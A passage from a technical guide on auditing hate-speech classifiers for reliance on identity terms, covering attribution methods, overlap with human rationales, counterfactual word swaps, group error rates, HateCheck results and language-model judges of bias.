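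8. Give a colleague the highest-scored words from a copy with a shortcut and from a clean copy, without saying which is which or what to look for. Record whether the colleague finds the planted word.
9. Run a deletion test as a secondary check. Remove the same number of words for every method, try at least two kinds of replacement and compare the results with those of the random scores.

If the methods disagree, the results on the weak version matter most, because real shortcuts are more like it. The auditor can then apply the best method to the deployed classifier and test every suspicious word by swapping it for another. If no method detects the weak shortcut, the auditor can't conclude that the deployed classifier ignores identity terms just because none appear among its top words.

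## Comparing word scores with the reasons people give

Many studies of hate speech classifiers compare the words an attribution ranks highest with the words people highlight as their reasons for calling a text hateful. This comparison measures plausibility. A platform can use it to judge whether an explanation will make sense to readers, but it is less clear what the comparison shows about the classifier.

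### Collecting human rationales

A human rationale is the set of words that a person highlights to justify a label. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, published the collection of posts that Ballestero Ribó later used to test phrase scores. The researchers found its 20,148 posts (9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab) with word lists from earlier hate speech research, so posts without a word that signals hate speech are probably rare in it.

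The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of the 621 people who took a trial with 20 posts, 253 went on to the main task. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. The majority label was hate speech for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814. All three people chose different labels for the other 919 posts, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

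If most of the people who labelled a post called it hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify this label. Some of them hadn't labelled the post themselves, so they were justifying someone else's decision. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the collection has 23.4 tokens.

Annotators often highlighted the group under attack as well as the insult. The three most common content words in the hate speech rationales are two slurs and a spelling of "Muslims", and these words appear in 30% of the hateful posts. Highlighting the target makes sense because hate speech, unlike other abuse, attacks a group. But it means that an attribution to an identity term can look plausible in a hateful post even when the model is using the term as a shortcut. The shortcut becomes obvious in a harmless post that names the same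 group, but the collection doesn't help there because annotators didn't highlight words in normal posts.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose annotators highlight "gay", "people", "stay" and "away" in "Gay people should stay away from my children", and the three words with the highest attributions are "gay", "away" and "children". Two of these three words are in the human rationale, so precision is 2/3. They cover two of its four words, so recall is 1/2. Token F1 combines the two figures:

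token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. Here it is 2/5 = 0.4. For a single text, token F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank explanations of that text in the same order.

A third measure, IoU F1, counts an explanation as a match only if its IoU with the human rationale exceeds 0.5, and then computes an F1 score from the matches. The explanation above falls below this cut-off, so it doesn't count. If it also included "stay", its IoU would be 3/5 = 0.6 and it would count in full, although its token F1 would rise only from 0.57 to 0.75. IoU F1 can therefore jump when many explanations move from just below the cut-off to just above it.

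Mathew and colleagues found that even classifiers that label posts well do not score high on plausibility or faithfulness. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two models trained with human rationales. BERT labelled 69.8% of posts correctly and had an IoU F1 of 0.120, while an older recurrent network labelled 62.9% correctly and had an IoU F1 of 0.222. These IoU F1 scores are for explanations taken from attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different tokens. With LIME explanations, the recurrent network again had the higher overlap, at 0.174 against 0.112.

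### Training a model to highlight the same words

Eilertsen and colleagues tried to raise the overlap by training BERT's attention to match the human rationales. They added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (1/L) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here L is the number of tokens and aᵢ is the share of attention that [CLS], the token from which BERT computes its label, pays to token i. The target rᵢ is 1 if at least half of the annotators highlighted the token and 0 otherwise. The weight λ controls the strength of the penalty, which applies only to hateful and offensive posts. These are the results on HateXplain, where classification F1 averages the scores for the three labels:

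| Penalty weight λ | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

The overlap grew thirtyfold, but from a very low starting point. In Mathew and colleagues' experiments, the attention of an ordinary BERT had an IoU F1 of 0.130 and a token F1 of 0.497. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. In the main results, which average five training runs with λ = 10, IoU F1 was 2.4 times that of the best earlier model, while token F1 was only 29% higher. The area under the precision–recall curve, which needs no cut-off, was 0.753, slightly below ordinary BERT's 0.778.

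Comprehensiveness did not improve either. It was 0.417 with λ = 10, compared with 0.447 for the attention of ordinary BERT, so removing the selected words affected the prediction no more than before, even though they now matched the human rationales far better. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, and rationale sufficiency did improve, from 0.057 to −0.013. A negative value means that the model was more confident when it saw only the selected words.

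This may be because the penalty applies to only one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT. The network could satisfy the penalty by copying the human highlights in that head while computing the label mostly with the others. Eilertsen and colleagues got nearly the same overlap, from 0.528 to 0.551, whichever of the 12 heads in that layer they trained, which suggests that almost any head can learn this task. The classifier's score for separating toxic from normal posts about the same group hardly changed, from 0.717 at λ = 0 to 0.716 at λ = 100, where 1 is perfect. Disabling the trained head and checking whether the predictions change would test this explanation.

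Attention weights also have no sign. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the trained head gave the two pieces of that word 99% of its attention, and the model correctly labelled the post as non-offensive. Someone who saw only the highlighted word might think it had pushed the model towards flagging the post.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two invented classifiers show what overlap can't detect. Let s be 1 if a comment contains a slur and i be 1 if it contains an identity term:

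f(s, i) = 4s

g(s, i) = 4i

Classifier f reacts only to the slur and classifier g only to the identity term. When a hateful comment contains both, annotators highlight both words. A perfectly faithful attribution highlights the slur for f and the identity term for g, so its intersection over union (IoU) with the human rationale is 1/2 for both classifiers. The scores are equal even though g relies on a shortcut and would flag "I am gay". An unfaithful method that highlighted both words for both classifiers would get an IoU of 1.

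A few slurs and group names account for so many of the highlighted words in HateXplain that a program could probably achieve a respectable overlap by highlighting every word on a fixed list, without running the classifier.

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found that overlap and faithfulness diverged. They used HateXplain and BullySent, a collection of 6,436 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each of four explanation methods, they trained a separate model with a penalty that pulled the method's word scores towards the human rationales. They then selected words in two ways, taking either a fixed number of the highest-scored words or all words above a threshold. The prediction drop is the fall in the model's confidence when these words are removed. Each cell gives the figure for a fixed number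 of words first, then the figure for a threshold.

| Method | HateXplain, IoU | HateXplain, drop | BullySent, IoU | BullySent, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.45 |
| IG | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.41 / 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

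On HateXplain, attention agreed best with the annotators, but removing the words selected by integrated gradients (IG) lowered the model's confidence more. On BullySent, LIME's words overlapped most with the annotators' when each method selected a fixed number of words, but not when a threshold was used.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that IG is the most faithful method on both collections, which holds in three of the four comparisons. The exception is BullySent with a fixed number of words, where gradient times input caused a drop of 0.68 and IG a drop of 0.41. Switching to a threshold doubled IG's drop to 0.82, possibly because the threshold selected more words and so removed more of the text. Because each method explained a different model, the differences between rows may come from the models as much as from the methods.

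### When disagreement reveals a shortcut

*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) compares explanations of BERT classifiers for English and Italian tweets. The collections contain 5,000 English and 6,000 Italian tweets, and slightly under half of the training tweets are misogynous. The researchers tested plain gradients, IG, Sampling and Occlusion, and SHAP, and examined attention weights. They checked faithfulness by removing one token at a time.

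The English classifier wrongly flagged "You are a smart woman". These are the scores for its words:

| Word | Change in probability when removed | SHAP | Sampling and Occlusion | IG | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| are | 0.011 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| a | 0.000 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| smart | 0.008 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
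| woman | −0.476 | 0.78 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.27 |

The high scores that SHAP and Sampling and Occlusion give to "woman" don't match the reasons people give, but they correctly describe the classifier, since removing the word lowers the probability by 0.476. An auditor who preferred methods that agree with people would have discarded the two that revealed the classifier's faulty reliance on "woman".

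The classifier also flagged "Ann is in the kitchen", with a probability of 0.53. Replacing "Ann" with "David" reduced the probability to 0.14. In another case, the explanations pointed to a vulgar term in a tweet that insulted a boy. The researchers then checked all test tweets containing that term and found that the problem went beyond one tweet, with a false alarm rate of 93% compared with 49% for the whole test set.

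Implausible scores can also reveal abuse that a classifier misses. An Italian example begins with a two-word obscene exclamation and continues with a crude remark about a woman. The classifier gave it a misogyny probability of 0.03, which rose to 0.97 when the first word was removed. Removing only the second word raised the probability by 0.80. SHAP gave the first word −0.69 but the second only −0.01, so even a method that did well in this benchmark showed almost none of the second word's effect.

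Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and Sampling and Occlusion, and consider gradients, IG and attention unreliable for this task. The evidence for this ranking is limited because they show scores for only a handful of texts, some of which they wrote themselves, and they alone judged whether the explanations were plausible.

IG's settings are another reason for caution. The printed IG scores for "You are a smart woman" sum to −0.63, although the classifier flagged the sentence as misogynous. This means the baseline had a higher misogyny score than the sentence, unless the special tokens' scores made the total positive or the numerical error was large. The researchers used Captum's default settings, which set the baseline to zeros, and did not report the output at the baseline or the completeness gap. Their results are a good reason not to use IG this way on BERT, but they don't show how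 it would perform with [MASK] tokens as the baseline.

An auditor therefore has to investigate an implausible score. It may come from a fault in the classifier, as with SHAP's score for "woman", or from a fault in the explanation. The auditor can usually tell which by removing or replacing the word.

### People disagree about the reasons too

Overlap measures treat the human rationale as the right answer, but annotators often disagree about both the label and the words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on HateXplain of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.46 for the labels.

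The average IoU between two annotators' highlights was about 0.35. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so a typical annotator's highlights would not count as a match for a colleague's. For a single text, an IoU of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.52. The rationale-trained BERT had a token F1 of 0.65, but it was compared with the combined choice of several annotators, which varies less than any one person's. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better than a human at finding the reasons.

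Muscato and colleagues give the example of a post attacking people who support "illegal immigration" and "islamic culture refugees". All three annotators highlighted "islamic", but only one highlighted "idiot", the most obvious insult. That annotator called the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech. Their highlights reflect different ideas of what was wrong with the post, so averaging them would not reveal a single true reason.

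Researchers also combine annotators' highlights in different ways. Suppose one annotator highlights "gay people" and "stay away" in the earlier example, and another highlights only "stay away". The explanation "gay", "away", "children" has an IoU of 0.4 with the words that either annotator chose and 0.25 with the words that both chose. Qureshi and colleagues kept every word that any annotator highlighted, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues kept only words that at least half of the annotators highlighted, so the two studies' overlap figures aren't comparable. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that including disputed words helped a HateXplain classifier more than keeping only the unanimous ones. This supports keeping disputed words in training, but it doesn't show which set of words an attribution should match.

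Muscato and colleagues propose giving each word a value that reflects how many people chose it, so that disagreement is preserved. They warn that a majority vote can discard the judgments of the people best placed to recognise subtle harm.

The labels are also in doubt. In Eilertsen and colleagues' test set, the model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and considered 335 of the labels questionable. Some posts labelled "normal", for instance, contained derogatory language about a group. Removing the 335 posts raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814. But the reviewers looked only at apparent errors, so removing posts was almost certain to raise the score, and doubtful labels that agreed with the model stayed in.

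### Whether highlights change readers' minds

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024), in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, tested whether IG highlights affect how people judge a text. They divided 114 participants into three groups of 38. Everyone saw the same 20 sentences, ten classified as misogynistic and ten as racist, and rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed with the classification. Participants rated each sentence first without an explanation and then with one.

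The first group saw the sentence with its words coloured by their IG scores. The second saw a list of the words with the highest total scores across the training data, and the third saw both. None of the three layouts had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, and their effects did not differ significantly from one another. The ratings depended mainly on the sentence and on the person.

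The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues chose group sizes to detect a large effect, and the estimate for coloured words was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.63, so effects several times as large in either direction would fit the data. Participants had also committed to a rating before they saw the explanation, and one commented that the language was so obvious that choosing an answer was quick. Highlights might matter more for ambiguous posts, or for moderators who see them from the start.

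A few participants used the highlights to criticise the model. One found them "strangely unfocused", and another pointed out that the model had not highlighted "big lipped", a phrase with a racist history. The researchers suggest that platforms could collect such comments to correct their models. This would work only if the highlights were faithful to the model, because otherwise users would be correcting errors in the explanation.

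### When plausibility is the right aim

Some explanations are meant to help people understand a rule. If a moderator removes a comment, the notice to its writer should identify the words that broke the rule and explain why. The notice does not need to explain why the classifier flagged the comment, and a model trained on human rationales could help draft it.

An automatic removal is different because a notice that claims to explain the classifier's decision has to be faithful as well as understandable. Suppose a classifier flags "Gay people should stay away from my children" because of the word "gay", but the notice highlights "stay away". The highlight reasonably shows what is wrong with the comment. But if the same person later writes "My brother is gay" and the classifier flags that too, they could not have learned the reason from the first notice.

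Highlights may help moderators find the relevant passage in a long post. A platform can test this by measuring how quickly and accurately moderators decide with highlights, with random highlights, and with none. The test should pay particular attention to false alarms, because plausible highlights could persuade a moderator to confirm a flag that the classifier raised for a bad reason. Moderators would be less likely to make that mistake if the platform presented the highlights as a reading aid, separate from any explanation of the classifier's decision.

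Plausibility is the wrong criterion for choosing an attribution method for an audit, and training a classifier's attention to match human rationales may hide a shortcut from the auditor. Penalties on the attributions of identity terms are instead meant to change what the classifier relies on. The best place to look for implausible scores is in harmless comments that the classifier flags, because no word in them is a good reason for the flag.

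## Auditing a classifier for reliance on identity terms

A harmless comment that the classifier flags, with most of its score on "gay", gives an auditor a lead. An audit then has to establish whether the classifier treats groups differently in general, and by how much. It can proceed in this order:

1. Choose the groups to compare and list terms for each.
2. Collect real comments that mention them, and write template sentences.
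3. Swap the groups in each text.
4. Compute individual unfairness from the swaps.
5. Compute sensitive token reliance from the attributions.
6. Compare the two.
7. Read individual comments, especially where the two disagree.
8. Report error rates for each group.

### Groups, terms and texts

Wang and colleagues compare groups within one characteristic at a time: black and white people for race, women and men for gender, and Christians, Muslims and Jews for religion. They exclude comments that refer to a group with a slur, since a slur can be a good reason to flag a comment. They also exclude comments that mention more than one group. This makes it simpler to swap one group for another, but it removes comments that compare groups or argue about them, so an auditor should check some of those separately.

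No list of identity terms is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a short list by measuring reliance only on "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", while still measuring unfairness with 222 words per gender. The attributions identified biased predictions almost as well as with the longer list. But pronouns are very common, and no equally small set of words covers most comments about religion or sexual orientation.

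The list also needs control words that name no group, such as "tall". If "I am Muslim" and "I am Jewish" both score 0.9, swapping one for the other leaves the score unchanged and the classifier looks fair. Comparing both sentences with "I am tall" would expose the problem. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found a possible case of this problem in Perspective API. Swapping one religion for another changed its toxicity scores little on average, perhaps because it treated all references to religion as similarly toxic.

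Templates make the cause of a difference in scores clear because only the identity term varies. Liu and Avci used harmless templates such as "Being [identity] is wonderful" and toxic ones such as "You are a moronic [identity]". But few people write like this, so the audit also needs real comments, preferably from many writers. Hartmann and colleagues mention a well-known collection of tweets in which one person wrote 90% of the racist tweets. An audit based on such a sample would mostly measure how the classifier handles that person's style.

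### Swapping the groups

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a probability of 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%. To measure such differences, they swap the identity term in a text for others from a list of 50 and average the absolute changes in the score. Wang and colleagues' individual unfairness averages first and takes the absolute difference afterwards:

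individual unfairness(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups|

Here f is the probability of the label that the classifier predicted for the original text x, and x′ is the same text with another group in it. The individual unfairness of "I am gay" is again 0.915 − 0.085 = 0.83. It is also 0.83 for "I am straight", because the predicted label there is "not toxic", and the probability of that label also falls from 0.915 to 0.085 when the group is changed.

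The order of averaging makes no difference with two groups, but with three, changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a comment about Muslims has a toxicity probability of 0.5, the version about Christians 0.1 and the version about Jews 0.9. Each swap changes the score by 0.4, but individual unfairness is 0 because the other two versions average 0.5. Garg and colleagues' measure gives 0.4 because it averages the sizes of the changes. An auditor comparing religions should use their measure or report every swap separately.

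The change in the logit is also worth recording, because an audit based on probabilities alone could miss large logit changes when the classifier is very confident. For "I am gay", the change is 2.38 − (−2.38) = 4.76.

Some swaps should change the score. A stereotype about one group may be meaningless when applied to another. Garg and colleagues give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", of which only the first is a common insult. They expected such cases to be rarer among harmless comments, so they analysed harmless and toxic comments separately, which is a sensible default. Even then, someone should read the pairs with the largest score changes before counting them as unfair.

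### Measuring reliance on the term

Sensitive token reliance is the identity term's attribution score. If a comment contains several terms, Wang and colleagues use the score with the largest absolute value and keep its sign, so scores of 1.2 and −2.0 give −2.0. Summing or averaging the terms' scores led to similar results.

Liu and Avci averaged the IG scores of identity terms over their Wikipedia test comments, using the toxicity probability as the output. The average was 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual", 0.071 for "queer", 0.030 for "teenage" and 0.012 for "lesbian". Across the whole vocabulary it was −0.002. These averages show which terms to examine first, but they combine abusive and harmless comments, and a high score on an identity term is clearly a fault only in the harmless ones.

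They don't print the word scores for "I am gay", so the scores below are invented to fit the two known logits, assuming a baseline logit of −3 and a classifier in which the words don't interact.

| Comment | "I" | "am" | Identity term | Sum of scores | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am gay" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.08 | 5.38 | 2.38 |
| "I am straight" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.62 | −2.38 |

The reliance scores differ by 4.76, exactly the change in the logit when the words are swapped. The two numbers always match when words don't interact and both sentences use the same baseline. A mismatch suggests an interaction or a numerical error.

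Individual unfairness is the same for both sentences, so it can't show whether "gay" raises the score or "straight" lowers it. The reliance scores suggest that "gay" raises it, but this depends on the baseline. With a baseline logit of 1.58, the same classifier could have reliance scores of 0.50 for "gay" and −4.26 for "straight", which still differ by 4.76. Comparing both sentences with the control sentence "I am tall" helps because it requires no baseline. If "I am tall" scores about the same as "I am straight", "gay" is the word that shifts the score.

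### Comparing the two and reading comments

High reliance and high unfairness in a harmless comment are good evidence of a shortcut. When only one of them is high, the auditor has more to check:

| Reliance | Unfairness | Possible reasons | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The classifier reacts to all the groups alike, or the attribution is wrong | Replace the term with a control word |
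| Low | High | The new term causes the change, or the original term's effects cancel in its IG score | Run occlusion, and compute the new term's score too |
| Low | Low | The classifier doesn't use the term here, or another word carries the information about the group | Look at the other high-scoring words |

For example, a comment about a mosque may score high because of the word "mosque", even if replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" has no effect. The auditor should therefore also read a random sample of comments, including ones that neither measure flags.

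Highlighted words can help people judge these comments, depending on the method. In a small experiment by Wang and colleagues, annotators read 48 comments that the classifiers had labelled correctly and rated from 1 to 5 how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between these ratings and individual unfairness was 0.43 when annotators saw absolute occlusion scores, 0.40 with attention and 0.34 with signed occlusion scores. It was only 0.12 with the L2 norm of gradient times input, although annotators found those highlights the easiest to interpret. Four of the six annotators said that unsigned highlights helped them more. The experiment didn't include IG, and 48 comments are too few to rank methods whose results are close.

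### Error rates by group

Error rates show how a classifier treats the comments people actually write, rather than texts altered by swaps. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. Wang and colleagues measure the disparity in either rate by adding up how far each group's rate is from the average of the groups. With two groups, this sum equals the difference between their rates.

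In one fine-tuned BERT model, false positive rates for comments about black and white people differed by only 0.5 percentage points, but false negative rates differed by 10 points. For religion, average individual unfairness was 1.3 points, but the disparity in false negatives, summed over three groups, was 31 points. An auditor who had only swapped words or only counted false positives would have missed these differences in false negatives.

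Garg and colleagues explain why a classifier can also have equal error rates for two terms but poor swap results. If the terms appear in different contexts in the test data, the classifier can label all those comments correctly and still fail when someone puts one term into the other's context.

Estimating error rates precisely takes many comments. Suppose the classifier flags about 10% of harmless comments and the auditor has 200 harmless comments for each of two groups. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The auditor should calculate error rates at the threshold the platform uses, and report the number of comments and a margin of error for each rate.

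### What test suites add

Auditors who write their own templates tend to test for the faults they already have in mind. To draw on wider experience, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) based *HateCheck* on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Its 3,728 short English texts are divided into 29 tests, each of which covers one ability of the classifier. Eighteen tests contain hate speech, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble it. The templates cover women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

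The researchers tested two BERT classifiers, trained on the Davidson and Founta collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja. These are the percentages of texts that each system labelled correctly in December 2020 and January 2021:

| Texts | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
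| Positive, such as "I love [IDENTITY]" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja's perfect results on neutral and positive texts mean little, because it flagged hardly anything and missed 91% of the hate speech. An auditor should always read results for harmless texts alongside those for hateful ones.

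Perspective's results again show that treating groups equally is not enough. On the template texts, its accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups, but it flagged 46% of the positive statements, including sentences like "I love [IDENTITY]". The Davidson classifier's accuracy was less even, at 35% for texts about women and at least 69% for those about every other group.

The suite can show that a classifier fails but not why. If it fails on negated hate, it may be reacting to the identity term, to "die" or to both, and IG or a further swap can help show which. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. They suggest creating training examples that resemble the tests a model fails, but a classifier trained that way then needs new test sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten other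 languages, usually 27 per language. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalent, so an auditor has to write those tests with people who know the local usage.

### How well attributions find biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions that rely heavily on identity terms are the ones that change when the group mentioned changes. They used fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and three prompted language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on Civil Comments and Jigsaw, another collection of online comments. They compared 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, partly because a vector of scores can be turned into one number per word in several ways.

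Their main measure, the fairness correlation, shows how closely individual unfairness and sensitive token reliance are related across comments. They compute both for each comment, then calculate the Pearson correlation between them separately for each combination of predicted label and group, such as comments about black people that the model classified as toxic. The fairness correlation is the average of the absolute values of these correlations. It is 1 if reliance and unfairness have a perfect linear relationship in every combination, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

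The table gives results for race on Civil Comments. The last column shows comprehensiveness on BERT, averaged over different numbers of masked words. DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the network's layers, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of masked texts.

| Method | Fairness correlation, BERT | Fairness correlation, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
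| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| IG, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| IG, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.08 |
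| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and the L2 norms of gradient methods did best on Qwen3-4B. Averaging the signed scores did much worse than taking the norm in most cases. For integrated gradients, switching from the norm to the mean lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.45 on BERT and from 0.25 to 0.04 on Qwen3-4B. The broad pattern also appeared with other models, on the Jigsaw collection and in a smaller test on the sentiment of tweets.

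This counts against the advice to add up a word's signed scores, because the mean is just the sum divided by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. The sum would have done equally badly. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of getting the direction of each word's contribution right. Part of the problem may instead be the comparison, because individual unfairness has no sign. If an identity term scores +3 in one comment and −3 in another, swapping it may change both predictions a lot, but the signed scores are at opposite ends of the scale. Taking the absolute value of the sum would remove this problem. The researchers did that only for occlusion, where it made little difference, so it is unknown whether it would help IG.

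This supports selecting comments for an audit by the norm or an absolute value of the attributions, and keeping the signed sum to show the direction of the effect.

Even the best correlations leave most of the variation in unfairness within a label and group unexplained. Reliance accounts for about a third of that variation at a correlation of 0.57, and about 6% at 0.25. IG is therefore a useful guide to which BERT predictions to check, but a poor one for Qwen3-4B. The paper doesn't state which baseline it used for IG, and a different baseline could change the results.

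### Why a faithful method may not help

The table shows no link between how faithful attributions are and how well they find bias. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling fairness correlation. Absolute occlusion scores had the highest fairness correlation and almost the lowest comprehensiveness. Averaging IG's signed scores instead of taking their norm more than doubled comprehensiveness but made IG worse at finding bias.

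Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that comprehensiveness depends on the scores of all the words, while the fairness correlation uses only those of the identity terms. The second is that masking a word is a different change from replacing it with another group's name. If "gay" and "straight" both raise the classifier's score by 2, masking either word changes the score a lot, but replacing one with the other doesn't change it. The norms are also at a disadvantage in deletion tests because they have no sign to show whether a word raises or lowers the score.

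An auditor can choose a method for this audit by computing each method's fairness correlation directly on a few hundred comments in which the groups are easy to swap, and picking the method that does best. A deletion test is the wrong way to make this choice.

### Choosing between models

A developer with several versions of a classifier might want to pick the one that relies least on identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of selection with seven versions of each fine-tuned model and four prompts for each language model, most of them designed to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on a validation set, then checked whether this ranking matched the ranking by average individual unfairness on the test set. For Civil Comments, the validation set had 500 comments for race or gender and 200 for religion.

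Some attribution methods gave good rankings, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation set worked better and usually took less computation. For the prompted models, it put the versions in exactly the right order. The comparison favours direct measurement because it uses the same quantity on both sets, but developers should prefer it for the same reason.

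The researchers suggest that attributions fail here because methods for reducing bias change the attributions as well as the predictions. Comparing two comments within one model avoids this problem. A model can also rely heavily on identity terms without being unfair in their sense, if it reacts equally strongly to every group.

Nothing they tried predicted which version would have the smallest gaps in error rates. Even the gaps on the validation set ranked the versions no better than chance. A developer who picks a model for its small error gap on a few hundred comments may therefore be relying on random variation.

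### Asking a language model about bias

It would be simpler to ask a language model to judge whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made for comments about race. In one version, they showed the judge the prediction and asked whether stereotypes or biases had influenced it. In another, they asked the judge to name the five words that had most influenced the decision, and counted the prediction as biased if these included an identity term. They compared both versions with a rule that selects the half of the predictions with the largest gradient norm at the identity term.

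The unfairness figures below are averages in percentage points. They should be high for the predictions a good judge selects and low for the rest.

| Judge or rule | Predictions selected | Average unfairness, selected | Average unfairness, rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
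| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient norm, upper half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B selected only 86 predictions when asked directly, and these were less unfair than those it did not select. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better, but the 10% of predictions it selected contained only about 17% of the total unfairness. The gradient rule selected half of the predictions, and these contained about 98% of the total unfairness.

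The gradient rule may succeed partly because it separates uncertain predictions from confident ones. If the researchers took gradients of the probability, saturation would give confident predictions both small gradients and low unfairness, whether or not the model relied on the identity term. An auditor can test for this by measuring unfairness on the logit, or by checking how well the probability's distance from 0.5 performs on its own.

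The comparison still gives no reason to trust the judges. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also casts doubt on a model's written reasons for a toxicity verdict as evidence. The researchers tested three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Ministral on texts from five collections. Each model first classified a text as toxic or not and listed its reasons. The researchers then showed it the list and asked whether it needed more reasons. For toxic verdicts, they also presented each reason alone and asked whether it was enough. For non-toxic verdicts, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the others needed support.

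The first answers were mostly relevant and confident, but the models often rated their reasons insufficient or added new ones. The largest Llama model rated its full list sufficient for more than 90% of the texts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did so for about 40% to 60%, yet it added new reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral rated its original reasons sufficient only three times across all the collections.

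The models did worst on the sufficiency of single reasons, which Mothilal and colleagues score from 0 to 1. A model scores high if it confidently rates one reason as enough and then generates no confident new ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.36, and no other model, including the largest, scored above 0.15 on any collection.

Part of this apparent inconsistency depends on the study's standard, which treats any one valid reason for calling a text toxic as sufficient. A moderator could reasonably think that two weak signs together justify a flag when neither does alone. The study also measures consistency, not faithfulness. A model's answers could consistently support the reason "it insults a religious group" even if its verdict would change for another religion. To test for this, an auditor has to change the religion in the text and get a new verdict.

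### Why not just swap words

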